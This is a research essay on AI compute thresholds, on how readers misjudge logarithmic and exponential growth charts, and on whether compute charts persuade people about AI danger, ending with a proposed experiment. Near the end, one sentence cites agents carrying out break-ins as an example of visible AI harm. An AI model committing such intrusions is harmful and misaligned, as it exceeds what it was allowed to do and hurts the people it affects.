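Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, just as they would be for Aguirre's proposed caps. Epoch AI reports estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Over three years, that compounds to between 6 and 150 times, so a model just below 10²⁶ FLOP could match one that would have needed between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁸ when the law passed. A regulator worried about biological weapons could lower the threshold in response to the same trends that lead a regulator worried about its workload to raise it.

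Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examines a similar idea, a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. That threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could manage.

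The drawback is that such a rule tracks the size of the largest training runs rather than the danger. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, a record-setting model would drop below the moving threshold after about 17 months. That would make sense if the main worry were unknown abilities, which should appear first in the largest models. But a model that can help someone build a weapon would be just as useful to an attacker after 17 months, and more people would probably have access to it.

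## Do people read logarithmic growth charts correctly?

Almost everyone can see that a line on a logarithmic chart is going up, but about half of readers misjudge how much it rose or whether the increases are getting bigger. They do much better with a linear axis, but people who look at linear charts often expect too little future growth. These findings come mostly from charts of epidemics and animal populations, so applying them to AI charts is an inference.

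### Exponential growth bias

When something grows by a fixed percentage, people tend to guess far too low a figure for where it will end up. This is exponential growth bias, and researchers have found it with pollution, financial decisions and epidemics. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, restate a formula for it that Wagenaar and Sagaria proposed in 1975. If a quantity starts at κ and grows by a fraction ρ each day, its true value after t days is κ(1 + ρ)^t. People's guesses behave like

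guess = α × κ(1 + ρ)^(βt),

where α is at least 1 and β is between 0 and 1. Both equal 1 for someone with no bias. A β below 1 means that the person guesses as if less time had passed.

In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 116 students at Swiss universities, mostly in subjects such as law, medicine and architecture, to imagine a country with 974 infections growing by 26% a day. The students had to guess, without a calculator, how many infections there would be 30 days later. The answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90% guessed too low. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day would give about 8,600, so the median student did allow for some compounding. If α is 1, the median guess corresponds to a β of 0.39, as if only 12 of the 30 days had passed. Knowing about the bias didn't prevent it, since 83% of the students thought most other participants had guessed too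 low.

The infections in this question grow about a thousandfold. At Epoch AI's rate of 4.4 times a year, training compute grows that much in 4.7 years.

### Reading what is already on the chart

In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of US COVID-19 deaths (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). Roughly half saw a linear axis and the rest a logarithmic one. The researchers asked whether deaths had risen more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April. They then asked a similar question about an invented infection, which nobody could answer from memory of the news.

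Scientists also have trouble with these axes. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (2018), Menge, MacPherson and colleagues surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses. *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017) reports their early results by question. Respondents looked at charts of how rabbit and chipmunk populations changed with distance from the edge of a habitat.

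In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues gave 95 Lithuanian students a chart of invented COVID-19 cases in three countries. About half the students studied foreign languages and half computer science.

| Readers | Question | Correct on linear axes | Correct on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Which period had more new deaths? | 84% | 41% |
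| American adults | The same for an invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Ecologists | Overall score | 93% | 56% |
| Ecologists, early results | Is the population rising or falling? | 98 to 99% | 98 to 99% |
| Ecologists, early results | Which population changes more steeply? | 86% | 32% |
| Students | How many cases were there on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| Students | Which day had the bigger increase? | 95% | 42% |

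(The American percentages follow from the regression coefficients that Romano and colleagues report.)

Fewer than half of the Americans who saw the logarithmic chart chose the correct period on the first question. The growth rate was falling, so the line rose more steeply in the earlier period, although more people died in the later one. The students made a similar mistake, with 52% of those who saw the logarithmic chart thinking that two equal steps up the axis meant two equal increases in cases. Many also read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it stands for about 300.

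Training helped less than one might expect. The computer science students did no better than the language students at first. Menge (2018), in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, reports that ecologists' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. A journal also rejected an earlier version of the ecologists' paper, partly because a referee misread its axes, taking distances of 1 to 100 metres for 10 to 10¹⁰⁰ metres. However, Menge and his colleagues used only graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes, and compute charts usually have just one, so their percentages are a rougher guide to compute charts than the results of the other two studies.

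Logarithmic axes also make growth seem slower. In one experiment in Ryan and Evers (2021), *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, 265 online workers rated the growth of COVID-19 cases on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.3 among those who saw linear charts and 4.5 among those who saw the same data on logarithmic charts. When the researchers showed participants both types at the end, only 43% could identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph.

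Two other comparisons found no difference between the axes. In another experiment by Ryan and Evers, 384 workers ranked three countries by how soon their cases would double, and did equally well with either axis. The logarithmic axis should have helped, because a steeper line on it means a shorter doubling time. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart, and found no effect on their opinions about confinement. They didn't test whether people understood the chart, so their result doesn't conflict with the table.

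### Forecasting from a chart

The case for logarithmic axes is stronger when people have to predict what happens next. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) explained logarithmic scales to 122 volunteers, then showed them the first 20 days of five invented epidemics and asked how many cases there would be on day 30. Each epidemic appeared on both linear and logarithmic axes, and each axis ended either at 1,000 cases, which fitted the data, or at 10,000, as if to leave room for a more advanced outbreak elsewhere.

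People underestimated less with the logarithmic axis, and their guesses for the slowest-growing epidemic were close to the right answer. For the faster-growing epidemics, guesses were lowest with the linear axis that ended at 10,000, which put the first 20 days near the bottom of the chart. When the linear axis fitted the data, guesses for these epidemics were about as accurate as with the logarithmic axis. Much of the problem with linear axes in this experiment therefore came from extending them far beyond the data.

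The Lithuanian students were also better at predicting from the logarithmic chart whether the Czech Republic's cases would follow Spain's large outbreak or Finland's small one. With that chart, 96% answered correctly, compared with 60% with the linear chart. When the students had to give a number, the linear group guessed too low and the logarithmic group guessed too high.

The American experiment gave the opposite result. The logarithmic group predicted an average of 71,250 deaths a week later and the linear group 63,429, while the actual figure was 54,256. Both groups guessed too high on average, the reverse of exponential growth bias, probably because growth was slowing. Ryan and Evers also found larger errors with logarithmic axes in two experiments, with 266 and 403 workers, but the analysis they had registered in advance showed no significant difference in either. They changed the analysis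 because the planned method left in some wildly wrong guesses. That reason is sensible, but choosing a new method after seeing the data weakens the finding.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that these studies conflict because logarithmic axes make a chart harder to describe but easier to predict from. This explanation fits their own results and those of Hutzler and colleagues, but not Ryan and Evers's second experiment, in which cases grew exactly exponentially and the logarithmic group still seemed to do slightly worse. Several different groups of people have had difficulty reading amounts from logarithmic charts. The advantage for forecasting is less certain, and probably depends on whether growth continues at the same rate.

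### One compute series drawn both ways

Suppose training compute grows by exactly 4.4 times a year for ten years, and somebody plots it on two axes, each a metre tall.

| Years before the latest model | Height on the linear axis | Height on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 cm | 100 cm |
| 1 | 23 cm | 90 cm |
| 2 | 5 cm | 80 cm |
| 3 | 1.2 cm | 70 cm |
| 5 | 0.06 cm | 50 cm |
| 10 | under a thousandth of a millimetre | 0 |

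On the linear axis, the line looks almost flat for seven years and then shoots up, with more than three-quarters of the rise in the last year. The position of this apparent turning point depends only on the chart's date. A chart of the same trend drawn five years earlier, with its axis shortened to fit, would have had the same shape, with the sudden rise five years earlier. A reader could easily mistake the turning point for a sign that something had recently set off the growth.

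The linear version can also make future growth look too small. Someone who expects next year to add as much compute as last year did will predict 1.8 times the current compute instead of 4.4 times, and 2.5 times instead of 19 times after two years. The error could be worst for smaller developers, because on a linear axis tall enough for Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3 is less than a centimetre from the bottom, much like the early epidemics on the stretched axis.

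On the logarithmic axis, the line climbs ten centimetres every year and looks unremarkable. A reader who calls the growth steady is right about the rate, but wrong if they mean that each year adds a similar amount, because the last step adds 3.4 times as many operations as all the earlier steps together. Individual dots are also harder to read. On a chart with hundredfold grid lines, such as Roser's, a dot halfway between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP stands for 10²⁵. Someone who made the students' mistake would read it as about 5 × 10²⁵, five times the true value.

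Compute charts may well be harder to read than the charts in these experiments. The students' chart covered three orders of magnitude, while a chart from AlexNet to Grok 4 covers nine. Most people are also less familiar with FLOPs than they were with COVID-19 cases by April 2020. On the other hand, a compute chart usually shows dots scattered around a trend line, and readers may get a general impression of growth from it without trying to work out amounts.

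### Doubling times, captions and explanations

People estimate growth more accurately when they are given a doubling time instead of a percentage. Schonger and Sele told another 111 students that infections doubled every three days, which is the same growth as 26% a day. These students' median guess was 256,000, compared with 15,000 among students given the percentage, and 67% guessed too low, compared with 90%. When growth was slower and the correct answer was about 13,000, the median guess was 5,000 among students given a rate of 9% a day and 15,000 among those given a doubling time of eight days. Readers would therefore probably understand "doubles every 5.6 months" better than "grows by 340% a year". The experiment didn't test multiples such as "4.4 times a year", which may be easier to understand than percentages.

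A short caption may not be enough to help people read a logarithmic chart correctly. *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), a blog post by Romano and his co-authors, reports that the charts in the American experiment came with brief explanations modelled closely on those in the New York Times. Even so, only 41% of the logarithmic group got the first question right. Everyone received an explanation, so the experiment did not measure how much the explanations helped.

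Longer explanations have worked better. Ryan and Evers showed some participants a nearly two-minute Vox video about COVID-19 charts and others a video about painting. The Vox video reduced the effect of the logarithmic axis on people's ratings of growth but didn't remove it. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed students two explanatory slides and added more labels and grid lines to the charts. Among students with logarithmic charts, correct readings of the day-6 figure rose from 35% to 89% for those studying computer science but only from 50% to 58% for those studying languages, a discouraging result for anyone writing for the general public. The slides may also account for only part of the improvement, because the students were answering the same questions for the second time and the study had no comparison group that did so without this help.

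Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made better estimates when they worked through intermediate steps. A writer could apply this to compute by giving the multiple from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and then from GPT-4 to Grok 4. None of these experiments tested vivid comparisons such as Aguirre's, in which everyone on Earth calculates for a billion years. Such a comparison conveys the size of one training run, but a reader would need comparisons for at least two runs to learn anything about growth.

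Romano and his co-authors recommend that newspapers use a linear chart, or at least print both the linear and logarithmic versions. They considered testing how people read the two charts together but chose to have larger groups instead. They expected people who saw both to rely on the linear one. If readers of compute charts did too, they would get a better idea of the amounts, but many might still see a sudden take-off in the last year or two.

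## Do such charts persuade without an explanation of the danger?

Charts of AI training compute probably don't persuade many people without an explanation of the danger, but no published experiment appears to have shown people such a chart and then measured how worried they were or which policies they supported. The nearest evidence comes from research on charts about drugs and COVID-19, explanations of global warming, and messages about AI.

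Three results are plausible. A compute chart might convey urgency only to readers who already think more capable AI is dangerous. It might persuade nearly everyone, because a graph looks scientific and people trust data. Or it might leave people who aren't already worried unmoved, or even excite them about the technology.

### Do people believe a claim more when it comes with a graph?

The best-known evidence that graphs make claims more convincing is a study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University. They gave about 60 people a short description of a new drug that cut the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%. Half of them also saw a bar chart of those two numbers. According to Newswise's *Blinded by Non-Science*, 96.6% of the people who saw the chart believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 67.7% of those who didn't. Tal's later account, The Jury Expert's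 *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (2015), compares this to an earlier finding that people were more convinced by claims for unproven remedies, such as shark cartilage, when the description included jargon they didn't understand, such as "angiogenesis inhibitor".

In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen repeated the chart experiments four times, with 623 people in total, and did not reproduce the result. In the first experiment, 90% of people believed in the drug without the chart and 87% with it. The next two also found no benefit from the chart, and in the last, with 160 Americans, the chart made people more doubtful. From all four experiments together, they concluded that the chart had very likely reduced belief in the drug.

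They also found that the chart probably helped people understand slightly better how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, people who saw the chart made errors about a third smaller when estimating how many of 20 patients would still catch a cold. So even when a chart persuades people, it may do so by making the facts clearer. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking people to recall one number half an hour later, but someone can remember a number without understanding it.

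These failures make it doubtful that a graph persuades just by looking scientific. However, two bars that repeated numbers from the text are a poor substitute for a compute chart, which shows hundreds of models over decades and might impress people more because it has so much data.

Readers' existing beliefs seem to matter more. In *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization* (2014), Pandey, Manivannan and colleagues compared charts with tables of the same data. Charts were more persuasive for people who were neutral or already leaned towards the message, while tables were more persuasive for people who leaned against it. Dragicevic and Jansen found something similar in their American experiment, where the chart did relatively badly among people who doubted that a drug company could prevent colds.

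Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023), in *When do data visualizations persuade?*, studied what people learn from scatterplots about topics they already have opinions on. People with strong attitudes changed their beliefs less after seeing the data, and there was little sign that anyone's attitudes changed. A reader of a compute chart could likewise learn that training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year without changing how they feel about AI.

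The World Economic Forum's *Charts change hearts and minds better than words do* (2018) reports a study that found charts more persuasive than words. A compute chart may well convey growth better than a paragraph would, but readers would still have to learn elsewhere why the growth is worrying.

### A COVID-19 chart with and without an explanation

The closest test of a bare chart against an explained one is by Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*. On the day before Thanksgiving in 2020, they divided 1,592 Americans at random into four groups. One group saw a bar chart with a 40% risk that somebody at a dinner for ten would have COVID-19, in a community where 4% of people were infected. Another saw the same chart at the end of a step-by-step illustrated explanation of the calculation. The third group read a story by someone who had caught the disease at a family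 dinner, and the fourth saw the chart with a paragraph from the story. (The 40% is too high. If infections are independent, the risk is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%.)

The researchers analysed the 532 people who planned to eat with others from outside their home. In early 2022 they ran a similar experiment about an invented disease and analysed everyone who passed the attention checks. The changes below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are the midpoints of the confidence intervals that Fansher and colleagues report.

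| What people saw | Change in concern, 2020 | Change in concern, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | −4.8 | −1.0 |
| Chart with explanation | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Chart with part of the story | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| Story alone | +4.0 | −0.6 |

In 2020, the people who saw only the chart became less concerned, even though their estimate of the risk rose by about 8 points. Fansher and colleagues think people may distrust surprising data if they can't see where it comes from.

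The 2022 experiment found no reliable difference in concern between the four groups, so the evidence does not establish that bare charts backfire. Even in 2020, the explained chart's 5.5-point advantage over the bare one missed the strict standard that the researchers had set because they were running many tests. About a month later, the groups were equally concerned and had made similar holiday plans. The two experiments suggest that a bare chart is unlikely to make people much more worried.

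In 2022, people who received the explanation rated their understanding of the data about 12 points higher than those who saw only the chart. People who felt they understood the data trusted it more, and people who trusted it were slightly more concerned. But multiplying the three estimates in the researchers' model (12.1 × 0.75 × 0.09) gives an increase in concern of only about 0.8 points out of 100 through understanding and trust.

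An explanation might matter more for AI. Everyone in the 2020 experiment already knew why catching COVID-19 was bad, so the explanation only had to show where the 40% came from. Someone looking at a compute chart may not know why more compute could hurt anybody.

### Does explaining the mechanism change people's minds?

Research on global warming has tested explanations of this second kind. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark first asked 270 park visitors and students in San Diego how global warming works. In short, sunlight warms the Earth, which gives off the energy as infrared light, and greenhouse gases absorb some of that light, so the energy escapes more slowly. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and nobody correctly described the absorption of light.

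In later experiments, Ranney and Clark surveyed people before and after they read a 400-word explanation. Among 80 students at Berkeley, average acceptance of global warming rose from 6.20 to 6.54 on a nine-point scale and was still 6.44 about four days later. Among 38 online workers, it rose from 6.3 to 6.6, and those who came back after several days had kept the gain. The gains were small, but the text takes only a couple of minutes to read.

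Participants who answered the same questions twice, with an explanation in between, may have guessed what the researchers were hoping for. Ranney and Clark checked for this by having some students skip the first set of questions, and found no cause for concern. But these experiments had no comparison group that read 400 words about something else.

Their sixth experiment is their strongest evidence that an explanation isn't essential. They gave 38 people seven statistics about climate change without explaining the mechanism, and acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8, at least as much as with the explanation, so data alone can change people's minds. However, these statistics were chosen to bear directly on whether global warming is happening, and one of them was about the scientific consensus. A compute chart is one or two steps further from its conclusion, that AI is dangerous, than these statistics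 were from theirs. Participants also had to guess each number before seeing the answer, which makes a surprising figure harder to ignore. A presenter could do the same with a compute chart by first asking the audience to guess how much training compute has grown since 2012.

Dan Kahan, a social scientist, is more pessimistic about such efforts. As Skeptical Science describes his view, people's political and cultural identity can be so strong that facts don't persuade them. Ranney and Clark reply that conservatives in their experiments changed their minds about as much as liberals did. But each of the experiments where they report this had only 38 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

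Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020), in *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*, randomly assigned 140 online workers to read a text about the greenhouse mechanism, a text about the consequences of warming, or no text. Average belief in human-caused warming on a seven-point scale was 5.9 with the mechanism text, 5.8 with the consequences text and 6.0 with no text, so neither text had a detectable effect. Most participants already believed in human-caused warming, which left little room for either text to raise the average.

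Rotman and colleagues still conclude that explaining the mechanism works, because people who said the study had changed their understanding also believed more strongly in global warming. The link was strongest among conservatives. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers randomly assigned only the texts. People who were already open to the idea may have been more likely to say they had learned something.

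In a second experiment, 270 students watched a video about either the mechanism or the consequences. On a five-point scale, understanding of the mechanism rose from 2.0 to 3.2 among those who watched the mechanism video and from 2.0 to 2.5 among those who watched the consequences video. The researchers again found an effect on belief only through improved understanding. A short explanation therefore fairly reliably teaches people how something works, but its effect on their beliefs is small and uncertain.

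### Messages about AI

Tests of messages about AI have mostly compared different harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that stories about extinction fail partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. A compute chart might run into the last two problems, because it shows exponential growth and nothing about the reader's life.

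Engagious (2026) tested messages in two rounds. The argument that AI makes people dumber did poorly at first, because people who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. The argument that replaced it, that AI is dehumanising, did much better. Conservatives were more afraid than liberals that China or another rival could get hold of chips and use them against the United States. A chart about computing power might therefore make some viewers think of a race with China before unsafe AI. But people can rate an argument highly without changing their minds, and neither of these tests involved a compute chart.

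Longer explanations of catastrophic risk seem to have some effect, though the evidence is poor. In a pilot that an advocate describes in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on educational material, and 79% said they had become more concerned. But people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to report more concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among 89 people who attended an event at Harvard, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They had chosen to attend, and 93% already agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority, so the result is weak evidence about people who aren't worried.

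In a controlled experiment, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults try generative AI. Using it did not make them feel more at risk, and it gave them a more positive view of the technology. This is some support for the idea that people who see AI's progress without a warning may be pleased by it. But the same people also became more supportive of progressive social policy, so liking a technology doesn't stop people from wanting protection against its effects.

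None of these tests isolated a compute chart's message that AI is advancing very fast. They also measured such different things that their results can't be used to rank descriptions of speed, harms and mechanisms by persuasiveness.

### The carbon dioxide curve and the ozone hole

The rising curve of carbon dioxide measured at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958 is probably the most famous chart of the cause of a danger. To see why it matters, people have to know that the gas warms the planet and that the warming does harm. Maps of the ozone hole over Antarctica, which became familiar in the 1980s, showed damage and needed less explanation. People had to know only that ozone blocks ultraviolet light, because most had already felt that light's harm as sunburn.

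Rotman and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Americans who believed in global warming fell from 79% in 2007 to 68% in 2015, while the carbon dioxide curve kept rising. In contrast, governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone, only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. Maps of the hole don't fully explain that agreement, since those chemicals were much easier to replace than fossil fuels.

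Ranney and Clark's survey in San Diego complicates this comparison. Almost nobody could explain global warming, but 80% accepted that it was happening. So people can believe in a problem without knowing how it works, perhaps because they trust scientists or have heard about the effects. And 74% wrongly named ozone depletion as a major cause of global warming. I suspect this is because damage to a protective layer is an easy idea to remember, and people borrow it when they lack the right explanation.

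The survey took place decades after both images became familiar, so it can't show what people understood when they first saw them.

A compute chart is harder to interpret than the carbon dioxide curve because experts still dispute how more compute would lead to disaster, whereas physicists agree about how carbon dioxide warms the planet. AI's closest equivalent to the ozone hole is probably an incident such as the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents, where people can see the harm without needing a theory.

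### Which answer fits best?

The evidence suggests that a compute chart mainly adds urgency for people who are already worried. In experiments by Pandey and colleagues, charts were most persuasive to people who didn't lean against the message, and Markant and colleagues found that strong opinions limit what people take from data. Senator Blumenthal had already decided that the country needed an AI regulator when he used the growth of chips and algorithms to argue for acting quickly.

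Even without an explanation of the danger, a chart of rapid compute growth might persuade people who already want AI developed cautiously but see no urgency. There could be many such people. In a US poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Yet respondents thought superhuman AI was much further away than expert-level AI, and few expected one to lead quickly to the other.

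But people can want regulation without accepting a particular account of the danger. If most of these people are worried about jobs or their children, as the message tests suggest, a compute chart may simply add to those worries. A campaigner who wants them to worry about losing control of AI would still have to explain why that could happen.

The idea that charts persuade through the authority of data has the least support, given the four failed replications. The reactions of people with no worries about AI are harder to predict. The COVID-19 experiments suggest that such people would be unmoved, and the British experiment suggests that some would be pleased, but none of these experiments used a chart of AI progress.

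### An experiment that would decide

A researcher could answer much of this question by randomly assigning people to four groups. One would see a compute chart, one would read an explanation of how capable AI could cause serious harm, one would get both, and one would get neither. The explanation should be about 400 words and contain no growth figures. People who don't get it should read something neutral of the same length. The chart should have a caption giving the doubling time, so that people who misread the axis still learn how fast compute is growing.

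The researcher should ask participants about their views of AI a week beforehand, to find out who is already worried without giving away the purpose. Afterwards, all participants would say how concerned they are, how excited they are, when they expect AI to outperform people, and whether they support measures such as compulsory safety tests. The three possible answers to this section's question predict different results.

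| Answer | Chart alone, people already worried | Chart alone, everyone else | Chart added to explanation, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency for the already worried | More concern | No change | More concern |
| Authority of data | More concern | More concern | More concern |
| Indifference or excitement | No change | No change, or more excitement | No change |

The most useful single number would be

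(both − explanation alone) − (chart alone − neither),

where each term is a group's average concern. If it is clearly above zero, the chart does more when people also know why AI could be dangerous. If it is close to zero, the chart adds about the same amount with or without the explanation, which might be nothing.

A researcher would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the chart's effects with and without the explanation. If half of the people were already worried, the same sample could detect an equally large difference between the chart's effects on them and on the rest, averaged over people with and without the explanation.

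A fifth group could read the growth figures in a sentence instead of a chart. If the sentence worked as well as the chart, people would be responding to the growth itself and not to how the chart looks. The researcher should also question everyone again a month later, because the differences in Fansher and colleagues' first experiment had disappeared by then.
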